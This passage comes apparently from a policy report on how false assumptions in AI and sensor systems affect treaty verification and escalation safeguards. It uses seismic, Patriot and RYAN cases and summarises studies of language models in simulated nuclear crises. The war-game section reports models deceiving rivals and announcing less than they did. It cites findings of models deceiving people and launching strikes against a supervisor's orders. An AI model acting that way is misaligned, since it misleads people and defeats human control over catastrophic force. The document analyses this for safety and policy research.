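The accusers' second argument assumed that the Soviet Union had tested right up to the treaty limit for about the first two years after it took effect. The largest explosions in Kazakhstan then became markedly bigger, with magnitudes rising from 5.8 to 6.2, so if the assumption was right, the later tests must have exceeded the limit. But the Office of Technology Assessment points out that nothing established the assumption. The Soviet Union may have started well below the limit, or moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from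 its Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya.

### How the error came to light

The strongest evidence against the Nevada assumption came from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface. Long Rayleigh waves largely avoid the hot rock that weakens P waves under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh found that, for 33 Soviet explosions, the Nevada formula for P waves gave yields three to four times as large as those from Rayleigh waves.

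When two methods disagree in this way, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one. The Rayleigh-wave formula was also based on an assumption, that explosions release little of the stress already stored in the surrounding rock. Seismologists could look for this effect in another type of surface wave, and Evernden and Marsh report no evidence that it had seriously distorted the estimates for the large tests after 1976. Another method used P-wave arrival times, because the hot rock that weakens P waves also slows them. It gave a bias of 0.45 between Nevada and Kazakhstan, in agreement with the surface waves.

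Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about ten, depending on the calculation, had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. Analysts who applied the same methods to American tests found about the same number above it. Measurement scatter could explain both results. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if a state carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, with a factor-of-two uncertainty in each estimate, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one would appear to be 225 kilotons or more. An agency that judges each test separately will almost certainly find a suspicious one eventually. Statistical studies of the whole series, including one by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

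Evernden and Marsh also argued that a larger correction made the pattern of Soviet tests look more like the American pattern, as one would expect if both countries built similar weapons. This is weaker evidence because it assumes that the rival designs and tests weapons much as one's own side does, and analysts could have used the same assumption to explain away a real difference. Even with a bias of 0.45, their estimates for five large explosions since 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons. They expected some detail of the seismology to explain the excess but had not yet identified it. Other seismologists, whose calculations the Office of Technology Assessment reproduces, found averages close to 150 kilotons for the six largest Kazakhstan tests between 1976 and 1986.

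On 14 September 1988, the two governments finally tested the formulas on an explosion that both could measure. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American specialists measured a Soviet nuclear test from inside the Kazakhstan site. Their system, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole near the explosive. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the wave's speed indicated the yield. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined P waves and surface waves to estimate the same yield from a distance. They obtained 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements, and concluded that the result supported earlier findings of Soviet compliance.

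One explosion could not establish the size of every earlier test, and CORRTEX also depended on assumptions. Its standard calculation assumes that the type of rock makes little difference during one stage of the shock wave's spread. American experience supported this for certain rocks, mostly silicates, but not for all. An error of one metre in the distance between cable and explosive could also change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. The agreement between the two methods was persuasive because they had different weaknesses. Hot rock far below Nevada, for example, could not affect a cable a few metres from a bomb in Kazakhstan. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, with a new protocol that provided for on-site measurement of larger tests.

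The dispute lasted for years even though seismologists had identified the assumption in the early 1970s and could express it as a single number. A machine-learning model would have made the assumption harder to find. If engineers had trained one on P waves from Nevada tests and checked it on other Nevada tests, it would have seemed accurate, because P waves alone give yields at that site with an uncertainty factor of about 1.45. In Kazakhstan it could have been wrong by a factor of three or more, with no sign of the error in its output. The Air Force's target-recognition program went wrong in a similar way when its sensor and viewing angle changed.

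### What AI does in treaty monitoring

Analysts of satellite imagery use AI mainly to decide where to look, with programs sending the most likely candidates to a person. Military platforms also do this, among other tasks. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) notes that NATO acquired Palantir's Maven system in March 2025 to combine data for its operational command, and that Russia and China are expanding automated decision support in early warning and targeting. Governments do not disclose how much such systems contribute to judgements about treaty compliance.

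In nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its surveillance cameras produce far more pictures than inspectors can easily review, so the agency has worked on machine-learning tools to pick out those showing relevant activity. These tools might rely on a false assumption about what normal work at a plant looks like. If an operator introduces a new type of container, the software could flag every harmless movement of it, or miss a movement that matters.

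In test-ban monitoring, computers at the international data centre in Vienna combine signals from stations around the world into provisional lists of events, which analysts then correct. Researchers have used machine learning to detect signals, match those from the same event and separate explosions from earthquakes. Nuclear tests have become so rare that most known explosions are old, and they come from a handful of sites. A classifier trained on them could learn the features of those sites along with the features of explosions.

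Error rates measured on real treaty work are hard to find in public, and the published figures for related tasks are hard to use in the alarm rule. Maven's published accuracy, for example, is a single percentage that does not distinguish missed objects from false alarms, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from it. Cannaday and colleagues' program found all the known missile sites in its search area, but there were only 16. A program that detects only 83 per cent of such sites would still find all 16 about one time in 20.

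A buyer who cannot measure a tool's errors may not discover them in use. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) makes the general point that people can recognise a bad output only if they have some ground truth to test it against. Commercial users usually get this soon enough, as when a lender sees whether a customer repays a loan. A false finding of treaty violation may never be tested decisively, particularly if the accused state would deny it whether or not it was guilty.

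### Better detectors and more sensors

Defenders of AI-assisted monitoring can reply that it should be compared with overworked analysts. A program can examine every image of every known base each day without fatigue, which no staff could do. It can also detect signals that people miss. An agency that refused to use AI would miss more violations and would still depend on its analysts' assumptions. These are good reasons to use AI to search for violations, but how much it helps to support an accusation depends on which errors it reduces.

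The detector in the earlier example catches 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant sites, with one site in a thousand in violation. Raising the detection rate to 99 per cent increases the share of alarms that are correct only from 4.5 to 4.7 per cent. Cutting the false-flag rate a hundredfold, to 0.02 per cent, increases that share to 83 per cent. But to show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-flag rate is that low, developers would have to test the detector on about 15,000 compliant sites without a single false flag. Those sites would also have to resemble the rival's, and few states have data on that many comparable sites.

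Adding a second sensor may be a cheaper improvement. Suppose a radar satellite and a camera satellite each have the original error rates, and their errors are independent. If both flag a site, their likelihood ratios multiply to 2,256, and the probability of a real violation rises from 4.5 per cent with one flag to 69 per cent with two. This gain from two mediocre detectors is the best argument for relying on several kinds of evidence.

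The gain shrinks quickly if the errors have a common cause, such as shared training images. If the second detector also flags half of the compliant sites that the first wrongly flags, the probability that a site flagged by both is actually in violation falls to about 8 per cent. An agency that tested each detector separately would get the same error rates whether or not the errors were linked. To find out, it has to test both detectors on the same sites and count how often they are wrong together.

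The seismic dispute shows the same effect in measurements. Averaging reduces random errors because they partly cancel. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, three independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, are together uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. An error that all the measurements share does not cancel. If a hundred stations had recorded P waves from Kazakhstan and their operators had all used the Nevada formula, the average would have been more precise but just as far from the truth. Rayleigh waves revealed the error because they did not depend on the same property of the rock.

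Whether errors are independent also affects how easily a state can cheat. A Defense Department official told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of appearing as 150 or less, and that three such tests had about one chance in 64,000 of all doing so. The second figure holds only if the errors are random and independent. If the monitoring side consistently underestimated yields and the other side knew it, all three tests might pass. The agency therefore distinguished random error, which a cheating state cannot predict, from systematic error, which it might exploit. In satellite monitoring, a learned assumption is a systematic error. If a state discovered that its rival's detectors miss launchers under a certain kind of netting,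 it could use that netting everywhere.

Data from separate sensors can also lose its independence after collection. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer and caused a false alarm of a missile attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI system combining all the warning sensors would almost certainly have taken the false alarm for a real attack, since a realistic tape supplies every signal that an attack would produce. The sensors were separate, but their data could be replaced at a single point. Only someone who looked beyond that data could have recognised the mistake. The same weakness could affect treaty monitoring if one program prepares images from several satellites before other programs analyse them.

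Ordinary working practice can have a similar effect. Agencies often use one sensor to direct another, for example by sending a camera satellite to photograph a site that radar has flagged. If the program analysing the photograph receives the radar's label, or the analyst sees it first, the second assessment is no longer independent. Analysts are especially likely to be influenced because people tend to accept a machine's output too readily. The camera also seldom photographs sites that the radar did not flag, so it rarely reveals what the radar missed. An agency can avoid part of the problem by withholding the radar's label until the photograph has been assessed and by photographing some unflagged sites at random. Both precautions take time and satellite capacity.

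On-site inspection provides a check that shares few of these weaknesses, though states restrict it because inspectors may learn military secrets. It can also supply the confirmed observations needed to test remote sensors, as the 1988 experiment did for seismology. For Russian missile bases, the most recent such observations date from 2020, when inspections under New START stopped. The United States could still test a launcher detector on images from the inspection years, but this would not show how the detector performs on vehicles, shelters or camouflage that Russia has introduced since.

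## How assumptions weaken safeguards against escalation

Seismologists had years to find the error in the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests, but a commander who receives a false warning of attack may have to respond within minutes. Escalation is an increase in the scale or kind of violence, such as a move from threats to conventional attack or from conventional weapons to nuclear ones. Armed forces use several safeguards to prevent accidental escalation. Software often estimates whether the conditions for using these safeguards apply, so a false assumption in the software can disable them even when everyone follows the rules.

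### What sets off a safeguard

Four safeguards against escalation can each depend on an estimate from the AI system they are supposed to restrain. Human approval requires an officer to agree before a weapon fires. Engagement limits restrict a weapon to certain targets, areas or times. An automatic pause makes software stop and wait for a person when its confidence is low. A crisis channel, such as a hotline, lets one government ask another for an explanation before responding.

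| Safeguard | Estimate it may depend on | Possible effect of a false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | The label and confidence on the officer's screen | The officer approves an attack on a harmless object |
| Engagement limits | The type of target | A civilian vehicle counts as a permitted target |
| Automatic pause | The software's confidence | The software does not stop |
| Crisis channel | The time left before an attack arrives | Leaders believe they have no time to call |

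Suppose air-defence software must pause and call an officer unless it calculates at least a 90 per cent probability that an approaching object is hostile. The radar evidence is 20 times as likely to come from a hostile missile as from a friendly aircraft. If the developers assumed that half of all approaching objects would be hostile, the software calculates a probability of 95 per cent and does not pause. If only one object in 100 is actually hostile, the correct probability is 17 per cent, and the software should have called the officer. The developers' figure might have been reasonable for a major war. Anyone who later read the log would find that the software had followed its rule.

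Estimates of time to impact can be especially damaging because they may cancel several safeguards at once. For example, a rule might let a crew skip a second sensor check when impact is estimated to be less than four minutes away. If software mistakes a passing aircraft for a missile, it will also estimate a time of impact, even though the aircraft isn't going to hit anything. The same mistake then creates both the apparent threat and the reason not to check it. Adding safeguards gives little protection if they all use that estimate, just as a second sensor adds little if it shares the first one's errors.

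### The Patriot battery in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to a summary of the British board of inquiry's findings, published by the Ministry of Defence in 2004, the battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of the way it was flying and because it did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification. The software's criteria were very broad and covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

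Once the software had applied that label, the other safeguards gave little protection. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, and the display showed one coming towards them. A person had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. It also concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

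The broad criteria were only one of several causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace than they should have. With a working radio link, headquarters might have told them that a friendly aircraft was due. That information would have been useful because it did not depend on the battery's radar or classification rules.

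On 2 April 2003, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights in the 30 days of major combat. If each flight had passed a battery once and the software had misclassified only one in 10,000, about four friendly aircraft would still have appeared as missiles. The task force found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attack that the designers had prepared for, but most of the objects in the sky over Iraq were friendly.

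### The Soviet RYAN model

Unlike the Patriot software, which relied on an assumption about what a missile looks like, a computer model used in the early 1980s by the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, was built on an assumption about what a rival would do. The model was part of RYAN, a programme to warn Soviet leaders of an American first strike, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House, described the model in a secret 1990 report that the US government declassified in 2015.

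According to the board, the model combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, based on the factors that Soviet analysts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. It scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The operators considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 percent, but preferred 70. Below 40 percent, they would have considered it dangerously inferior. By 1984 the score was approaching 45 percent.

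The model's designers assumed that the United States might attack if it became decisively stronger. They therefore treated a falling score as a warning, although it contained no direct evidence of American intentions. If Soviet power had stayed constant while American power grew by a third, the score would have fallen from 60 to 45 even if no one in Washington was considering an attack. Like a zero-sum planning model, RYAN counted any American gain as a danger to the Soviet Union. More accurate economic data would not have corrected this, and might have made the warning look more reliable.

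RYAN also collected reports from KGB officers abroad, who could in principle have contradicted the model. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, later described how KGB headquarters told its stations to watch for signs of war preparations, such as lights burning late in government buildings. Officers who did not believe an attack was coming sent alarming reports anyway because headquarters had asked for them. Headquarters then treated those reports as confirmation.

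The score's influence on Soviet leaders is uncertain. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not really fear an imminent attack, but the advisory board later criticised those estimates as overconfident. Some of the declassified report's sources are hidden, and historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war in 1983. RYAN is therefore better evidence of how an assumption can turn into a warning than of how governments respond to such warnings.

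### Automation bias and human approval

People sometimes overrule machines. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of five American missiles to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Defenders of AI in command systems often rely on this kind of human judgement as a safeguard. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can weaken that safeguard. Lauren Kahn notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that this bias can persist even when other evidence contradicts the machine.

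*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured automation bias among students in a simulated cockpit. Some had only the instruments, which were always right, while others also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed about 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid's advice contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. These students had all the information they needed in front of them, which an officer looking at a target label seldom has.

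Students lack the training that crews have, and more experience may help up to a point. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to use its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short training course could therefore make an officer trust AI more.

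Military experts may also fail to adjust to what they know about a system. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024), 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, recommended how a naval force should use a new AI-enabled weapon in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither detail had a detectable effect on the recommendations. Forty-eight teams are too few to rule out a modest effect, and some experts might have distrusted the weapon whatever its accuracy. Still, the result does not support the idea that telling decision-makers about a system's limits is enough to make them more careful.

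Kahn argues that a person "in the loop" provides a false sense of security, but she does not conclude that people should always intervene. She gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier because the flight computer handles it more safely. Her example works because launches are well understood physically and the Navy has done many of them, so engineers know how often the computer fails. Nobody has a comparable record for software that estimates whether a nuclear-armed rival is about to attack. She also points out that armed forces can test equipment, train users and enforce procedures more thoroughly than most companies. That might reduce automation bias, but an officer would still lack independent evidence if none appeared on the screen.

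US policy has treated weapons differently from software that gives advice. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that the directive still did not cover decision-support systems in May 2026. They attribute this gap to a belief that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact. They argue that this belief is mistaken because the software shapes the available choices before a person sees them.

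One proposal would extend the directive to make a named person accountable for each engagement and require an operator to carefully review every target the software generates, at every stage. The software would also keep readable records of its reasoning. An accountable officer would have a strong reason to ask questions, but reviewing the same label at several stages does not provide several independent checks. The Patriot crew could have reviewed their target's label repeatedly without learning that the criteria behind it were too broad.

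### Language models in simulated crises

A language model in decision-support software carries assumptions, learned from text, about how states behave in a crisis and what counts as a loss. Researchers look for these assumptions by putting models into simulated crises and recording their choices.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on five models. In each simulation, eight copies of one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action for escalation and ran ten simulations per model from each of three starting situations. All five models escalated at first, even when no conflict was under way, and none significantly reduced its score over the 14 days. In the peaceful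 setting, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in that setting, none of GPT-4's, and 7 per cent of those chosen by GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training.

Rivera and colleagues suggested that the models had learned from scholarship on international relations, which pays more attention to how conflicts escalate than to how they end. They did not test this explanation. The five models are now obsolete, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest, but its design has influenced later work.

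In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) let newer models negotiate, bluff and remember. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. The models could reduce the level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options for conceding, even when it was losing.

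GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This pattern would be worrying if software estimated the time left before an attack, because a false estimate could change the advice as well as cancel the checks on it. The evidence is not decisive because, as Payne acknowledges, other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed to the difference.

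The games are also relevant to crisis hotlines. The simulation randomly replaced some choices with more aggressive ones and told only the player affected that the change was an accident. A government in that position could use a hotline to explain. In several games, Claude's written reasoning instead described the accident as useful cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Claude's announcements were mostly accurate when the stakes were low, but at middle levels of escalation its actions went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. A rival that had learned to trust its early announcements would have been misled once the stakes rose.

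A larger test from August 2026 gives a less alarming picture of nuclear use. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to eight models five times. In the 76 crisis scenarios, each model could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. Every model chose a nuclear attack in under 2 per cent of its responses. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and attacks together made up from 8 per cent of responses for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. That share also varied with the country the models were advising, from an average of 10 per cent for the United States to 31 per cent for North Korea, though some of the difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

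The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of crisis prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Software could run the question several times and pause when the answers differ. This would catch some unstable advice, but not a false assumption that produces the same answer every time. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in crisis scenarios, and it also chose nuclear attack most often.

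### Assumptions about what counts as a cost

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, changed the language of a prompt while keeping the strategic facts the same. Nine models advised a fictional country in the last round of a game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, so nobody could retaliate, and the prompt described its leaders as expecting to win. In a version where the country was certain to win without a nuclear strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched one in 12 of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese.

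A further test separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to write its analysis in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Neither instruction contained any military information. In some of the English answers, Claude reasoned that a launch had no negative consequences because the rules listed none. In the Japanese answers, it often mentioned civilian lives or moral duty, which the prompt had left out. In the original English test, Claude launched in one of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral vocabulary and in 11 of the other 17.

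The embedded assumption in those English answers was that deaths carried no penalty unless the rules mentioned them. The moral words may not have caused the restraint, since the model produced its reasoning and its decision together. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, so Japanese did not make every model cautious.

### Restraints written as instructions

Developers can tell a language model to avoid escalation or to wait for permission. Such an instruction is a weaker safeguard than a lock outside the model because it works only if the model interprets it as intended and follows it. Lamparth and colleagues compared simulations with and without three priorities from the president, in this order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid an escalating crisis. With the priorities, GPT-3.5 recommended firing at Chinese vessels more often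 and was more likely to let the AI weapon fire automatically. GPT-4 was less likely to recommend holding fire until the president approved, and both GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to recommend holding fire until fired upon. The first priority may have influenced the models most, but the experiment did not separate the effects of the three.

*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 14,400 simulations with 12 models to examine conflicts between a model's goals of being helpful, harmless and honest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that models in these simulations took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning ability did not remove the problem. A developer should therefore not count "ask permission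 first" in a prompt as human approval. The simulations do not show that a model could start a nuclear war alone, since a real launch would require codes, equipment and people outside the model.

A second model may not be a good substitute for a human reviewer. When Lamparth and colleagues had models simulate a discussion among six advisers, the advisers hardly disagreed. Describing all of them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions. A commander who read such a discussion might think it reflected several viewpoints when the model had supplied only one.

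### Whether the results apply to real forces

Researchers invented the scenarios in all these experiments, and the same model can produce very different results in different scenarios. Three of the experiments included GPT-5.2.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Nuclear attack in under 2% of responses |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear-armed state through a long crisis | Tactical nuclear use in 17% of games |
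| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a nuclear-armed state through a crisis with a fixed end | Tactical nuclear use in 100% of games |
| Touchent, English prompt | Win a game in which nobody can retaliate and victory is already certain | Nuclear launch in 100% of runs |

The percentages count different things, since a long game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon and a single question gives it one. None of them measures how often GPT-5.2 would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. Touchent deliberately made launching the best move under the rules, so a model that launched may have been playing the game well. The spread is itself a concern for safeguards, because the deadlines, goals and costs that someone writes into a military system's prompt could affect its advice more than the choice of model does.

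Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, draw the opposite conclusion from this sensitivity, arguing that if small changes can make a model more aggressive, others can make it less aggressive. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' simulation with one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

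Their result shows that some escalation in these experiments comes from careless set-up, and any armed force that uses such models should try the same measures. The measures are less convincing as a general solution, because they tested only one model and escalation still increased over the 14 days under every treatment. The score also gave no credit for achieving a country's aims, so advice to give way to an attack would have scored as an improvement. Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more alike but does not change the premise behind them. Prompting for de-escalation adds another assumption, which is sensible if the warning is false but may be dangerous if it is true.

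The experiments also lack a real chain of command. In an actual headquarters, a recommendation would pass through staff officers, lawyers and commanders, many of whom would reject an absurd one. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This makes a direct path from a chatbot to a nuclear launch very unlikely. The more realistic danger is that software changes what those people believe about the threat, the time available or their options. This danger applied to Patriot, which had a human crew, and to RYAN, which reported to human leaders.

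A list of options can hide an assumption too. Jensen and colleagues gave models only two choices in their 25 arms-control scenarios, to cooperate or not. GLM declined to cooperate 72 per cent of the time and Gemini 69 per cent. When the researchers repeated a small sample with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. The two-choice format had made some models look more opposed to arms control than they were. Software could mislead a commander in the same way if it offers three military options but leaves out a telephone call to the other side.

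Few studies compare the models with people. Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play the same game as the human experts. They found no significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. The models were therefore not consistently more aggressive than the experts, and the more capable models were no closer to the experts' choices. Jensen and colleagues tested later models but collected no expert answers, so their figures show which models choose nuclear threats more often, but not whether a human adviser would choose them less often.

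The newest of these experiments used models current in late 2025 or early 2026, and developers have since released more capable ones. Those may give better advice, but the results so far give no reason to assume so. The results support only one conclusion about a fielded system, which is that its makers need to test the exact version, prompt and data officers will use. None of the experiments did this for a military system.

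### Safeguards outside the system

Some limits work even if the system mislabels every object it detects. Examples are a cap on the number of missiles a battery can fire without new authority, a geographical boundary (provided that the weapon's position data are accurate), and a rule that an officer must telephone headquarters before the first shot. After reviewing Patriot, the Defense Science Board task force recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to support this. Such involvement is most useful when the operator receives information from another source, as the Patriot crew might have done through a working link to headquarters.

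Under these limits, a battery that must wait for a telephone call may lose the chance to intercept a real missile, and a commander who expects a mass attack will want exceptions for urgent cases. If an exception applies whenever the software classifies a threat as urgent, the safeguard again depends on the software's estimate.

Waiting is less risky for a government whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. It does not have to decide whether a warning is true before the missiles would arrive, so it can accept a fixed delay with no exceptions. A state that fears losing its forces in a first strike has more reason to act on an early warning, because it would lose more by waiting if the warning were true.

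## What inspectors can and cannot verify about a military AI system

A government can limit its own weapons without consulting its rivals, for example by capping the number of missiles a battery may fire or requiring an officer to telephone before the first shot. If two rivals agree to such limits in a treaty, each also needs a way to check the other's weapons. Verification has four steps. A treaty clause states what the parties may not do, negotiators choose a proxy that inspectors can measure, inspectors measure it with an agreed instrument, and they apply a rule that both sides accepted beforehand to decide whether the reading shows a violation.

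### How neutron readings identified a missile

All four steps worked under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the United States and the Soviet Union had to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres within three years. This covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that the Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister on its launch vehicle, and American negotiators feared that a canister might conceal an SS-20.

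Inspectors could not measure the range of a missile inside a canister, so negotiators chose the number of warheads as a proxy. An SS-20 carried three and an SS-25 only one. Nuclear warheads emit neutrons, and a detector outside the canister picks up a different pattern from three warheads than from one. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both kinds of missile at two Soviet bases. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks for later inspections. Under rules agreed that December, a missile passed if its reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark. If the difference was larger, the Soviet side had to open the canister for the inspectors.

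If every warhead emitted neutrons at the same rate, three warheads would give a reading 200 per cent higher than one, so a margin of 50 per cent allowed for measurement error without much risk of confusing the two missiles.

The method also depended on assumptions. Inspectors inferred the number of warheads from the neutrons, the type of missile from the number of warheads, and the range from the type, so an SS-20 with only one warhead might have passed. The rules gave some protection against this by letting the team pick one canister at random at each inspection and have it opened, whatever its reading. At the Votkinsk missile factory, American inspectors were also to use a machine called CargoScan to confirm that no missile leaving by rail was an SS-20. According to The Moscow Times (2015), CargoScan fell behind schedule because of its technical complexity and long negotiations over details,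 and Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty cited the delay as proof that nobody could verify peace.

*Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from an American weapons laboratory, notes that radiation detection was the only verification provision in the INF Treaty that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons. Sandia National Laboratories reported that inspectors later used neutron detectors under New START to confirm that objects were non-nuclear, as declared. In both cases the reading depended on what was physically inside the object, so a cheating state could have changed it only by altering or shielding the object.

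### A clause about human authorisation

According to Fujimoto and Benz, trained experts can check a neutron detector's physical measurements against an objective standard, but they have no comparable way to detect whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a neural network is doing by studying its internal calculations. Fujimoto and Benz judge that this research cannot yet produce evidence that AI experts in general would accept as conclusive.

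The wording of a treaty clause can itself make compliance hard to verify in software. Suppose two rivals sign a treaty that says "no engagement without human authorisation". Each has an air-defence battery with the same radar, launchers, computers and program. Before firing, the program checks for a human approval that covers the target. In battery A, an officer approves each target after it appears on the screen. In battery B, an officer signs a 24-hour approval every morning for anything the software classifies as an anti-radiation missile. Both programs follow the same code path, and the check passes in each. If the software mistakes an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, as Patriot did with a British Tornado in 2003, the officer in battery A has a chance to object, while battery B fires under the standing approval.

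Battery B's owner can claim that a person authorised every engagement, and the rival can reply that nobody authorised this one. The clause does not settle the argument because it does not define authorisation. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint about the phrase "human-in-the-loop". It notes that a loitering munition, which flies around an area until it finds a target, may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during a mission.

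Battery B depends on the assumption that the officer meant to approve whatever the software labels an anti-radiation missile. Inspectors would not find this assumption in the program, which is the same in both batteries, or in the approval signature, which is genuine. The table shows what they would find using the methods researchers have proposed.

| Inspection method | Battery A | Battery B |
|---|---|---|
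| Examine the equipment from outside | Radar, launchers, control cabin | The same |
| Look for specialised AI chips | Chips in the radar computer | The same |
| Add up the computing power used in training | A small total | The same |
| Compare the program with the declared version | A match | A match |
| Trace the fire command to its source | A person's approval of one target | A person's approval of a class of targets |
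| Interview the crew | An officer approves each target | An officer signs once a day |

The last two methods can distinguish the batteries, but only if inspectors know what to ask. Battery B's crew could also approve targets one at a time during an inspection and return to standing approvals afterwards.

A better clause would require a named person to approve each target separately after the system has detected it. Inspectors could then check that the log contains as many approvals as engagements and that each approval came after the detection. This assumes that nobody has falsified the log. Separate approvals would slow the battery down in a mass attack, so some states might reject the clause.

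### Limits on what outsiders can see

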